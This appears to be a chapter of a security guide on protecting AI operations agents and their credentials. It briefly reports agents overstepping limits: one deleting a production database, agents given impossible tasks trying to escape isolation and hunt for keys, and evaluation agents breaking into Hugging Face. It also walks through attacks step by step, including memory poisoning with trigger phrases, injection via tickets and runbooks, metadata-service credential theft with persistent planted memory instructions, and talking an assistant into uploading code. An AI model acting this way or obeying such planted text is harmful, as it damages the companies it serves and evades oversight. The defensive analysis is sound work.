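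Far fewer people can edit a company's runbooks than can file a ticket with it, so for many companies the realistic attackers are a dishonest employee and an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Many companies keep procedures in an internal wiki that most of the staff can change, because until recently only engineers read them, and an engineer might have questioned a strange step. A company can instead treat its runbooks like code and have a second person approve each edit. This seems worth the trouble for any runbook that an agent may carry out without asking for approval.

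### Incident histories and memory

Agents also learn from text they wrote. In Microsoft's example of high memory use, the agent recommended a restart partly because it found a note that a restart had worked in January. If an attacker persuades the agent that an old database package fixes failed checkouts, the agent may record this as the solution and find the record the next time checkouts fail, without the attacker having to send anything again.

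Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested a more deliberate version in *AgentPoison* (2024). They added malicious examples to the stored records of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handled health records. A particular phrase in a later request made the agent retrieve the malicious examples. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, although these examples made up less than 0.1 per cent of the records. The agents performed almost as well as before on requests without the phrase, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem.

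The researchers assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's memory and influence a later request. Both conditions are hard to meet with a chatbot that serves one person, but easier with an operations agent that saves its conclusions about each incident, because an outsider can influence those conclusions through a log and then trigger a similar alert. The experiment didn't test an operations agent, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't carry over to one.

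Help Net Security reports that Meged found a related weakness in OpenAI's Codex. When several stages of an automated job share a workspace, a later stage may trust what an earlier stage wrote. If the earlier stage reads a stranger's pull request, the stranger may be able to influence the later stage without giving it any input directly. Similarly, Cline's release job loaded program files from a cache without checking who had put them there.

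### The channels compared

The table sets out who can write to each channel, and how the text appears to the agent and to a person.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the agent takes the text to be | What a human reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | Any customer | A request, or a report of a fault | All of the text, if anyone opens the ticket |
| Issue or pull request | Anyone with an account on a public project, but only contributors on a private one | A description of a problem or a change | The visible text, without HTML comments |
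| README or similar document | The project's maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The project's usual procedure | An ordinary document |
| Runbook | Employees with permission to edit it | The company's approved procedure | All of the text, though often only when someone edits it |
| Incident history or agent memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it believed | A solution that worked before | A short conclusion, often without its source |
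| Tool description or extension | The publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's systems | Part of its own instructions | A familiar name and summary |

Text can also move from one channel to another. The shop's agent might read a false explanation in a customer's ticket and repeat it in three incident reports. An engineer who finds the same explanation in all three might then add it to a runbook. The customer's claim is now company procedure, and nothing in the runbook shows where it came from. The shop can make this less likely by having the agent record the source of each claim in its reports, so that the engineer can see that all three rely on one ticket.

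## Stolen, planted and misused credentials

An attacker who obtains the agent's credential can call the company's systems directly, without needing the agent to follow a false step added to a runbook. Those calls bypass the model, so its ability to recognise planted instructions can't stop them.

In a confused deputy attack, the agent makes the harmful call itself, so a more cautious model might refuse. An attacker who can use a stolen credential from their own computer doesn't need the agent, and the damage depends on what the credential permits, how long it stays valid and how soon somebody notices.

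Credentials can also cause harm without being stolen. An attacker can give the agent a credential for the attacker's own account, so that the agent sends data there. An agent can even do damage with its own credential when no attacker is involved.

### How a cloud machine gets its credentials

Anyone who copies a file containing a program's permanent key from a cloud machine can use the key until someone cancels it. Cloud providers therefore offer a *metadata service*, an internal web address that programs can reach only from the machine itself. A program requests a credential from this service and receives a temporary one for the machine's role. When the credential expires, the program requests another.

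The service doesn't check which program requests the role's credential or for what purpose, so any program on the machine can obtain it. This is a form of ambient authority, and it is safe only if outsiders can't influence what those programs request.

Web applications broke that condition long before language models did. Suppose the shop lets customers import a profile picture from a web address. The shop's server fetches whatever address the customer types. If the customer types the address of the metadata service, they may receive a credential instead of a picture. Security engineers call this *server-side request forgery*. It is a confused deputy attack, because the server can reach an address that the customer can't.

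An agent that can fetch web addresses has the same weakness, and an attacker can exploit it with a request in ordinary language. The shop's agent might have a web tool for reading a supplier's status page during an outage. An attacker could use a ticket to ask the agent to fetch the internal address as well and include the result in its reply. If the agent complies, the attacker has a working credential and no longer needs the agent.

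### Default roles that reached every agent

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents that customers build themselves. It is a different product from AWS DevOps Agent, though a company could use it to run its own operations agent. AgentCore runs each agent in a separate small virtual machine, where a metadata service supplies credentials for the agent's role.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the roles that AWS's starter toolkit created for new agents. The toolkit sets up the agent, its memory and its role automatically, so a developer doesn't have to write any permissions. Unit 42 found that each role covered every AgentCore agent in the account. An attacker who controlled one agent could therefore:

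- read or alter the memory of any other agent
- download any container image in the account (the packaged program that a service runs from), including its source code
- run code in any *code interpreter*, a separate environment in which agents execute programs
- start any other agent.

Some of these permissions made others more useful to an attacker. An attacker needed the identifier of another agent's memory to read it. The role did not provide this identifier, but Unit 42 found it in a file inside the other agent's image, which the role allowed an attacker to download. Code interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could run code in an interpreter whose role had many.

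Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025 and, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, published its findings on 8 April 2026. AWS replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes an attack that uses the same four routes and argues that the role's properties determine the blast radius.

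AWS's advice is correct, but it protects only the customers who read it. An agent with too many permissions still works, so nothing prompts a developer to replace the role when a trial project goes into production.

### One message to a public agent

Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, showed how an attacker could get that far with one chat message. It published the attack, which it calls AgentCorruption, on 8 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, explains how it worked:

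1. The researchers asked an agent, in an ordinary chat, to fetch the response of its metadata service and send it to a server they controlled.
2. The agent's web tool ran inside the agent's machine, so the metadata service answered with the credential for the agent's role.
3. The researchers used the credential from their own computer, and AWS accepted it.
4. The role allowed them to list every AgentCore agent in the same account and region.
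5. They could then download the other agents' code, read users' private conversations, start agents that were meant for internal use, and collect passwords and keys for connected services.

Only the first step involved a language model. The researchers built the test agent with a standard development kit and its built-in web tool, and it gave away its credential when a stranger asked. The experiment doesn't show that anyone attacked a real customer this way. A tool that runs commands worked as well as the web tool. Zenity concludes that the failure was in the platform's isolation, because any tool that can send outbound traffic can reach the metadata service.

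The stolen credential expired within hours, but the researchers made the damage last by writing instructions into other agents' long-term memory. Before every answer, those agents were to fetch a web address and follow the further instructions there. The researchers controlled the address, so they could change what it contained at any time. A user would still seem to be talking to the company's own agent. Cancelling the stolen credential would not remove the memory entries, so an investigator would also have to check the memory of every agent that the role could reach.

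AWS does not consider this a vulnerability. A spokesperson said the research showed "expected and documented behavior", and in April AWS closed Zenity's report about the metadata service as informative. That position is reasonable for the second step, since a metadata service exists to give credentials to programs on its machine, and the customer decides which tools an agent has. It is less convincing for the fourth and fifth steps. A public chat agent has no obvious need to read the private conversations of every other agent in the region, and customers who accepted the default role did not choose to grant that access.

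### What AWS has changed

AWS made the first part of the attack harder fairly quickly but took much longer to narrow the default role. Zenity reported the metadata problem on 25 December 2025 and the role on 12 January 2026. Since 14 February, AgentCore has used only the second version of AWS's metadata service, which requires a program to request a session token and present it with each later request. A simple web tool that can only fetch a URL can't complete this exchange.

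However, a tool that runs commands can complete it. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports tests from May 2026, after the change, in which code running inside an AgentCore machine still obtained the role's credential. The new version therefore protects agents with limited tools better than it protects operations agents, which often need to run commands.

Zenity retested the default role on 22 June and found the same permissions. By 29 September, the role could no longer start other agents, read private conversations or take passwords stored in AWS Secrets Manager, and AWS had restricted several other permissions. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made these changes. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that the excessive permissions lasted until at least September.

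Agents set up with the defaults today therefore get a narrower role than agents set up with the defaults in the spring. Customers who deployed agents earlier should check those agents' roles, since the new default doesn't necessarily change roles already in their accounts.

According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, AWS later announced IAM for Agents at its re:Invent 2026 conference. The service gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity and its own credentials. Separate identities make it easier to give each agent a narrow role, but they don't guarantee that the role will be narrow. The agents that Unit 42 examined also had their own roles, yet each role could reach all the other agents.

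### Routes that bypass the model

BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing privileged access, found a simpler way to obtain an AgentCore credential. An AWS permission lets its holder run commands as root inside an agent's machine. Because the commands run alongside the agent, they bypass the model and any guardrails around it. An employee with this permission can read the agent's credential from the metadata service and use it to do everything the agent's role allows.

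An administrator may grant the permission unintentionally, because a ready-made AWS policy for full access to AgentCore includes it. The shop might give a junior developer that policy for testing a customer service agent. If the operations agent runs on the same platform, the developer can also take that agent's credential and change production systems. BeyondTrust recommends denying the permission to everyone except a short list of approved users.

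Flaws in ordinary software can have the same effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two that BeyondTrust found in AWS's development kit for AgentCore, in a function that installs software packages. The function built a command from the package name it was given, so an attacker could use a specially written name to add their own command. AWS fixed the first flaw with a stricter check on names, but BeyondTrust got round that check too, and AWS issued a second fix.

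The name could come from a user, a file in an untrusted repository or other content that an agent had processed. The flaw exposed a credential only if the code interpreter had a role attached. AWS lets customers create an interpreter without one, and BeyondTrust advises them to do so whenever the code doesn't need to call AWS. Agents must have a role on AgentCore, so this advice can't protect them.

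### Listening to an agent at work

An attacker may be able to collect credentials without sending the agent anything. On 20 April 2026, the security firm Enclave published a critical flaw (CVE-2026-32173) in the gateway that carries live messages between Azure SRE Agent and the software that controls it. According to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure's SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*, the gateway did not properly check who was connecting. Anyone with an Azure account, which is free, could listen to another company's agent if they knew its web address, which was predictable.

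Enclave's researcher, Yanir Tsarimi, needed about 15 lines of code to connect. He watched the agent return deployment credentials for live web applications. An attacker could have used these credentials to attack the applications, even after losing access to the gateway.

Limits on the agent's actions did not help, because the eavesdropper never asked it to do anything. A company that kept its agent in Review mode, or gave it only read access, would have been as exposed as one that let it make changes. An agent that can read configuration may find passwords there and include them in its messages. Microsoft blocks the agent from opening Key Vault, but companies also keep credentials in less suitable places.

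Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. PointGuard AI, which sells security products for AI, lists no confirmed harm and no known widespread abuse before the fix. Hosting the agent let Microsoft repair it quickly for everyone, but it also meant that customers could not have found the flaw by checking their own settings, because the gateway belonged to Microsoft.

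### Attackers who collect AI keys

Attackers have been stealing credentials from AI systems throughout 2026. In March, Google's incident response firm Mandiant investigated thefts by a group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the group compromised software that other companies rely on and stole credentials for AI services. It also used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models.

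Gateways such as LiteLLM are attractive targets. A gateway passes a company's requests on to several AI providers and stores a key for each, so one break-in can expose all the keys. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* reports that attackers have used a known flaw in LiteLLM to gain full control of the server from an account with few privileges.

Amazon uncovered a larger campaign that began on 3 October 2026, and says it disrupted it on 5 November. Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* reports that the attackers ran AI agents that searched the internet for exposed applications, including LiteLLM, extracted their keys and tested them. The agents used the stolen keys to access the language models they ran on, so the victims paid for the search for further targets.

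Amazon learned this from the agents' own records, which they sent to decoy servers that imitated AI services. It could not confirm every result in those records, and a company's name on the target list doesn't prove that the attackers got in. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that the agents tried to reach cloud metadata services through server-side request forgery. Criminals are therefore already trying the technique that Zenity used in a test, although in this campaign they aimed it at flaws in applications and didn't have to persuade an agent.

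Columbus Post also describes a case that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, investigated. Attackers obtained a token from a system that built and deployed software. The token gave access to a whole account, worked from any network address and had no limit on the number of requests. The attackers made about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, though Cloudflare has not confirmed that any succeeded. An operations agent may well hold a token like this, because it has to reach many systems at unpredictable times.

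Defenders have little time to react. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports on an AWS study in which a decoy MCP server offered tools for obtaining cloud credentials. An attacking program used the right tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions and tested the decoy credentials within ten seconds. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including setting up ways to return later. AWS is not certain, but thinks the attacker was an autonomous agent because a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools.

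At that pace, an attacker could carry out more than 400 actions in an hour. A credential that expires after an hour is much better than a permanent one, but a thief can still do a great deal with it, so its permissions may matter more than its lifetime.

### A credential supplied by the attacker

Mandiant also tests companies' defences by attacking them with their permission. In one test, its staff targeted an internal AI assistant that managed code repositories and the systems that build and release software. Help Net Security reports that the testers convinced the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it a personal access token (a credential that lets a program act for a GitHub account) for an outside repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them there.

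The company had a list of approved internet domains that included GitHub. The list would probably have stopped an attacker who asked the assistant to send code to an unknown server. But the company's own code and the testers' repository were both on GitHub, so they shared a domain name. The token determined which account received the code, and the list restricted only domains.

The same gap exists for any service that hosts many customers. If the shop allows its agent to use a cloud storage service, an attacker can open an account with the same service and ask the agent to save a file to that account. To prevent this, the shop would have to restrict which accounts or repositories the agent can write to. That requires checking the request itself, because a firewall that filters only by domain name can't distinguish between accounts on the same service.

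Hardy wanted Tymshare's customers to supply the authority for the output file. Mandiant's testers did supply valid authority for the destination, which was their own outside repository. The assistant used that authority to write there, but it read the company's internal repositories with its own permissions, and nothing checked whether the testers were allowed to read that code. A design that checks only the destination would have allowed this, so the company also needed to check whether the requester was allowed to read the code being sent.

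The claim was true here, because Mandiant was conducting an authorised test. But a thief could have made the same claim, and the assistant could not have told the difference. As in the experiment on security logs, a false claim of authority can persuade a model that would ignore a cruder instruction. An engineer who received such a request could call the security team, and an assistant could at least wait for a person to confirm it through another channel.

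Help Net Security doesn't report which model the assistant used or how many attempts were made, so the case shows that the method can work but not how often. A company can block the method whichever model the assistant uses. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has published a proposal for a *credential broker*, software that holds credentials so that the agent never does. If the assistant could reach GitHub only through the broker, the broker could reject any request that carried a token from the chat.

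### Damage without an attacker

An agent can misuse its access even when nobody is trying to mislead it. In a case from Mandiant's report, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other services in less than an hour, which ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions in progress. Every call used a valid credential for a service the agent was allowed to use.

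Each call cost a little over three dollars on average, so no single call would have looked alarming. A limit of 500 calls an hour would have kept the bill under $1,700, assuming each call cost about the same. Neither a better filter for planted text nor a shorter-lived credential would have helped.

Deleting data is worse than overspending because the company may not be able to undo it. Zenity's *purpose built ai agent security architecture* cites PocketOS, where an agent deleted a production database, as an example of "autonomous tool misuse". Zenity distinguishes this from an attack in which someone plants instructions in a document or ticket, but says either can destroy a production database. How much a company loses depends partly on its backups. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports advice from AWS and SANS specialists to keep unalterable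 backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't access.

Agents may also look for more access than their operators gave them. Computertrends quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at AWS, on the agents his company uses for defence. He says that an agent given an impossible task becomes increasingly absorbed in the problem and then tries absurd things, such as breaking out of its isolated environment or searching for other keys. This is one engineer's observation, not a measurement. But if the shop leaves a database password in a file that its agent can read, the agent's blast radius includes the database, whatever its own role permits.

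These cases show how much damage a credential allows. If an agent can delete a database by mistake, a thief with the same credential can delete it on purpose, and an outsider can trick the agent into deleting it. A company can learn about this blast radius by reading the agent's permissions, which is better than learning about it from an accident.

These accidents are poor evidence of how often attacks succeed, though. Nobody had to overcome a model's resistance to planted instructions at PocketOS or the accounting company, so the incidents don't measure that resistance. Critics sometimes list accidents and attacks together as proof that agents are insecure, which makes it harder to see what would have helped in each case. A spending limit would have contained the accounting agent, but it would not have stopped Mandiant's testers, who needed only a few actions from the assistant.

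According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. This incident differs from both kinds of case because the agents themselves carried out the attack.

### What each case leaves in the logs

Use of a stolen credential can be hard to spot because the cloud provider records the agent's role as the caller. BeyondTrust warned that an attacker exploiting the package flaws could look like the application doing its normal work. The network address may reveal the theft if the request comes from outside the company's systems, but not if the attacker runs commands inside the agent's own machine.

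BeyondTrust found that, by default, AWS's standard log records when someone creates an AgentCore agent, but not when someone runs commands inside the agent's machine. Customers can turn on extra records that show who ran a command, when, from which address and on which agent, but not the command itself. A separate log, which AWS creates automatically for agents but not for code interpreters, contains the text of the commands. For AgentCore's browser tool, AWS records only general details of the session.

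For each case, the table lists what a company would probably find in its records and the control that would have helped most.

| Case | What the records would show | Control that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from the metadata service (AgentCorruption) | Valid calls by the agent's role, possibly from an unfamiliar address | A role that covers only that agent's own resources |
| Eavesdropping on Azure SRE Agent | No unusual action by the agent, and nothing else until someone used a credential | A proper identity check at Microsoft's gateway |
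| Deployment token in Cloudflare's case | Valid requests in unusual numbers | Limits on the token's reach, network addresses and request rate |
| Outside token supplied by Mandiant's testers | An upload by an approved assistant to an approved domain | A rule that names the repositories the assistant may write to |
| Runaway accounting agent | Valid calls, repeated thousands of times | A limit on calls or spending |

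Suppose the shop finds that its agent's role deleted a database. A thief may have used the credential, a customer's ticket may have misled the agent, or the agent may have made a mistake. The cloud provider's log alone may not show which happened, because each would appear as a valid call by the same role.

The shop can narrow it down by comparing that log with the agent software's own record of its tool calls. If the cloud provider recorded a deletion and the agent's software did not, somebody else probably used the credential, and the shop should cancel it at once. If both recorded it, cancelling the credential will stop further damage, but engineers still have to find out what the agent read before it made the call.

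## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

The agent's role permitted it to delete the shop's database, whether the cause was a thief, a misleading ticket or the agent's own mistake. A narrower role would have limited the damage in all three cases, and the shop can narrow the role without predicting which one it will face.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a strict test for such limits. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent should be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave it, a thief should be unable to use its credential from another machine, and the records should show on whose authority the agent acted. Any control that depends on the model refusing a request fails this test. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software that enforces such limits, but the test is still a good one.

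### From a separate identity to a broker

The simplest control is to give each agent its own identity instead of letting it share an engineer's account. The organization can then revoke the agent's access without interrupting anyone else's work. When a customer activates AWS DevOps Agent from AWS's support console, AWS creates a role that only its agent service can assume, and conditions on the role restrict which account and resource the service can act for. However, a separate identity isn't enough, as AgentCore's default roles showed.

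The company can then make the role read-only. AWS advises customers to list specific read actions rather than grant every action a service offers. Since July 2026, the agent has also been able to write and run its own code in an isolated environment, where AWS gives the code read-only access to AWS services.

Read access still carries a risk of disclosure. Since 5 August, AWS has let customers give the agent's investigation role permission to decrypt data, which increases what the agent could reveal.

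Some teams keep a read-only role for everyday use and a stronger one for repairs. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* sets up a programming agent this way, and treats a prompt that forbids changes as a guard against mistakes rather than a security control. The separation works only if the model can't switch roles itself, because otherwise an attacker whose text deceives the model can get it to take on the stronger role and make changes.

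Restricting which resources the agent can access limits the damage further. AWS customers can restrict the agent to certain regions, or to resources with a given name prefix or tag. The shop might allow access only to resources tagged "checkout". But anyone who can edit tags could then give the agent access to other resources, so the shop also has to control who edits them.

A short-lived credential still gives an automated attacker time to do damage, so it is better to make a stolen credential useless on another machine. Two internet standards, mutual TLS and DPoP, do this by tying a token to a secret key that stays with the program. The caller must prove that it holds the key, so a copied token doesn't work without it. This would have stopped Zenity's researchers from using an agent's credential on their own computer, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who can run commands inside the agent's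 machine and use the key there.

The strictest arrangement is a credential broker, which holds the keys to the shop's systems and makes the calls itself. A restart would work like this:

1. The agent asks the broker to restart the checkout service.
2. The broker checks the agent's identity and the limits set for the task.
3. If the request is within those limits, the broker calls the cloud provider with a credential that the agent never sees.
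4. The broker returns only the result.

Someone who takes over the agent can still request permitted actions, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. However, the broker becomes a valuable target, much as the LiteLLM gateway did. The broker must also remove secrets, such as passwords in configuration files, from the results it returns.

### Acting on a user's behalf

Unlike these controls, which apply the same limits whoever gives the agent work, delegated access has the agent act with the requester's permissions.

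A crude way to delegate access is to give the agent a copy of the user's own token. The agent can then do everything the user can, and the logs show only the user's name. A better method is *token exchange*, an internet standard published in 2020:

1. An engineer signs in and receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends her token and proof of its own identity to an authorization server.
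3. The server issues a new, short-lived token that names the engineer as the user and the agent as the program acting for her.
4. The service that receives the new token can check both parties' permissions and log both names.

In token exchange, the server can leave out permissions that the task doesn't need, but the standard doesn't require it to. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore rate token exchange as only a partial way to narrow authority.

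The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's (MCP) authorization rules requires each token to be restricted to a particular server, so a malicious MCP server can't use a token it receives on another server. Many servers lack far more basic protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a measurement by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, over 40 per cent of which offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the standard on which MCP's rules build, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

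### The intersection rule

With delegated access, the agent still has a role of its own, and the company may also set limits for the particular task. The safe way to combine them is to allow only what all three permit:

effective permissions = agent's role ∩ requester's rights ∩ task limits,

where ∩ means "what the sets have in common". If an action is missing from any of the three sets, the agent can't perform it.

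Suppose the shop's agent has a role that lets it read logs, restart services, change package versions and edit configuration. The table shows how the rule applies to three ways of starting a task.

| Start of the task | Requester's rights | Task limits | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks for a higher refund limit | Read order logs | Read order logs, edit refund settings | Read order logs |
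| An administrator asks why checkouts fail | Everything in the shop | Read logs, restart the checkout service, change its packages | Everything within the task limits |
| An alert reports failed checkouts, with no user | Read logs, restart the affected service | Read logs, restart the checkout service, change its packages | Read logs, restart the checkout service |

The clerk can't raise the refund limit through the agent, even if the model attempts it, because the clerk's own rights don't allow the change. The task limits alone would have allowed it.

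An alert has no rights of its own, so somebody has to decide which rights to put in that row. If the software treats a missing user as unlimited, the rule loses one of its three conditions, but if it treats a missing user as someone with no rights, the agent can't even read a log. The shop in the table instead gives this alert a small set of rights. A package change would have to wait for an engineer, whose rights would then replace the alert's. Since a visitor can set off the alert by sending bad requests, the shop should include only actions that it would let a stranger trigger.

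### An administrator misled by a stranger

The intersection rule gives much less protection when the requester has broad permissions. If a visitor's false diagnosis leads the agent to install a vulnerable database package while it is working for the administrator, all three sets permit the change. The task limits include package changes because a bad package is a common cause of failed checkouts.

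The rule still stops the visitor from reaching the payroll system, which is outside the agent's role, and the website's configuration, which is outside the task.

Adding the rights of whoever wrote the text as a fourth set would block the change, but software can't yet reliably tell which text caused a request. A more practical measure is to give investigations fewer rights than the people who request them. The administrator's question could start a read-only task, and a repair could require a separate request with its own limits. The administrator might still approve the wrong repair, but a planted log entry alone could no longer cause the agent to change a package.

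### AWS's separate role for changes

AWS DevOps Agent uses different roles for investigations and for changes to AWS accounts. In May 2026, when the agent's tools could not yet change resources, AWS documented a limit on the permissions customers could add to the investigation role, according to AWS's *Document history*. When AWS added write actions on 25 August, it required a second role for them. That role is not configured by default, so a customer has to register it and turn the feature on.

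AWS's ready-made policy for this second role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits every action on every resource, except in nine services that mostly manage identities and accounts, where it allows a few read actions. If nothing else restricted it, the agent could shut down any server or read any password in Secrets Manager.

However, AWS describes the role as a ceiling and narrows the permissions for each change. Takayama explains that once a person approves an operation, the agent's software prepares a *session policy*, a temporary set of permissions that covers only that operation and its resources. The temporary credential allows only what both the role and the session policy permit. A session policy can include only operations on AWS's list of supported operations.

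AWS blocks the agent from some operations regardless of what its role permits or who approves them. The agent can't delete resources or change permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do. It also can't pass a role to another service, such as a new server, because that could indirectly give the agent more access.

According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, each approval applies to one paused tool call, so approving a restart doesn't approve the agent's next action. AWS also logs who approved each action.

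The change runs with the action role's permissions, not the approver's. AWS's description of effective permissions includes the role and the session policy, but not the approver's rights. Unless AWS checks those rights separately, a junior operator could approve a change that they couldn't make directly. Customers can avoid depending on such a check by restricting the agent to people who could make the changes themselves.

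The session policy also doesn't cover systems outside AWS. Since 22 September, customers have been able to set up their own GitHub connection and choose read-only or write access. A customer that carefully limits its agent in AWS could still let it rewrite code in GitHub.

For changes within AWS, this design gives strong protection against an agent that tries to do more than someone approved. It protects less if a false diagnosis has persuaded both the agent and the approver, because AWS then issues a credential that permits the change the attacker wants.

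### A missing check in Azure SRE Agent

All these limits depend on software checking permissions correctly. On 6 August 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Azure SRE Agent, CVE-2026-62830, that it attributed to "missing authorization". Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record, which gives the flaw a severity of 9.9 out of 10.

The attacker needed only a low-privilege account, and nobody else had to click or approve anything. Microsoft also rated the effects as reaching beyond the agent. It had an official fix by the time the flaw was disclosed and classed exploit code as unproven, so the score measures what the flaw made possible rather than any known harm.

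Microsoft's one-sentence description doesn't identify the missing check. Callahan (2026), in *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow*, places it in the process that lets the agent act on an administrator's behalf, but cites no source for this. Callahan also reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. If the flaw was where Callahan places it, the requester's rights effectively did not limit what the agent could do, so someone with few rights could use the agent's.

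A similar omission let outsiders listen to the same product in April. According to Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent · CVE-2026-32173*, the software checked that a caller's token was valid, but not that the caller was allowed to access the company's agent.

As with that flaw, customers could not have fixed this one themselves, but they did control the agent's own role. If the August flaw gave an attacker the agent's permissions, as Callahan claims, the attacker could have done much less harm to a customer who had left the agent with the Reader role than to one who had made it a Contributor.

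### Authority that can only shrink

An agent that gives part of its task to a sub-agent also has to give it some authority. In the invoice example, the user's read-only restriction disappeared at this point, and the finance sub-agent made a payment. The remedy is to forbid each agent from passing on more authority than it received.

Common software for building agents doesn't apply this rule by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran one framework, LangGraph, with a scripted agent and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three restricted an agent's tool calls or narrowed authority between agents unless a developer added the restriction. None claims to be an authorization system, so the lack of restrictions is a missing layer rather than a bug.

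They also reviewed MCP's authorization rules, which offer partial protection but don't require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another. The paper's two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit records, but both list narrowing as unsupported. None of the other eight standards they reviewed met all their requirements alone.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker that issues a new token at each step. Each token is short-lived, covers only one sub-agent's part of the task, and works only for that sub-agent. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 when all agents shared one broad credential.

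Both figures follow largely from the set-up, because the researchers chose the size of the tasks and gave the shared credential access to everything. The more useful finding is that the sub-agent's reach depended on its task and would not grow as the company's systems grew. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a further test and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. None of these tests used a language model.

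Dantuluri and Sundi's claim that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks is too broad, because an attack like the visitor's package change falls inside the delegated task.

### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tested a similar idea with language models. DelegateGuard is a monitor that runs outside the model and checks every action that moves data. It keeps a *grant* for each agent, which records:

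- who holds the grant, and for what purpose
- which kinds of data the holder may handle, identified by labels
- which operations the holder may perform
- which *sinks*, or destinations, the holder may send data to
- how many more times agents can pass the authority on
- whether someone has cancelled the grant.

An agent can create a grant for a sub-agent only if the new purpose is the same as its own or part of it, and

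labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent),
operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent),
sinks(child) ⊆ sinks(parent),
depth(child) < depth(parent).

Here ⊆ means "is contained in", and depth is the number of times agents can still pass the authority on. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it. Without that rule, a sub-agent might start a queued job after the user cancelled the task.

Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions limits what it can do directly, but doesn't make its output reliable. The shop's agent might ask a sub-agent to summarise the checkout logs, giving it permission only to read them and return a summary. If a log entry leads the sub-agent to try sending the logs to an outside address, DelegateGuard refuses because that address isn't among the sub-agent's permitted sinks. But the sub-agent can still include a false diagnosis in its summary, which the main agent has the authority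 to act on.

Tran-Truong and colleagues created 45 attacks on office tasks such as sorting email and reviewing code. Each attack used planted text to try to make a sub-agent send data to a forbidden place, pass on more authority than it had, or continue after cancellation. Two small open models attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the DelegateGuard monitor blocked every attempt. The researchers acknowledge that any correct monitor would have done so, because every attack involved an action that the grant did not allow.

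In longer conversations, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data without protection. With DelegateGuard, nine did (20 per cent), and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. The experiment included only nine attacked code reviews, so DelegateGuard failed in every one, although it stopped all leaks in the other four types of task.

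The researchers prove that a monitor of this type can't avoid the problem. It decides without looking at the content of a message, so if it lets the agent post a harmless comment, it must also let the agent post one containing a secret.

The same reasoning applies to repairs, which the experiments didn't cover. Distinguishing a safe package version from a vulnerable one requires checking the individual call.

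A fixed list of approved destinations is much simpler to build than DelegateGuard and leaked at the same 20 per cent rate in tests of complete tasks with scripted agents. In ten other cases, an agent tried to continue after cancellation or to send the wrong data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten and the list blocked none. A company with a single agent could therefore start with a list and add a system like DelegateGuard when it begins to use sub-agents.

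DelegateGuard also depends on accurate labels. In its design, trusted software labels the data so that an agent can't remove the labels. But in the tests against an attacker who tried to evade the monitor, the prototype accepted whatever labels the agent declared.

### Narrow roles in an unforeseen incident

Somebody has to write the initial grant, and mistakes in it can let attacks through or block legitimate work. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked exactly as before. In three of the 11 configurations they tried, a set-up error blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

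A company will notice a missing permission sooner than an unnecessary one, because employees complain when an agent can't do its job. An unnecessary permission causes no complaints until someone misuses it. As a result, roles tend to accumulate permissions over time.

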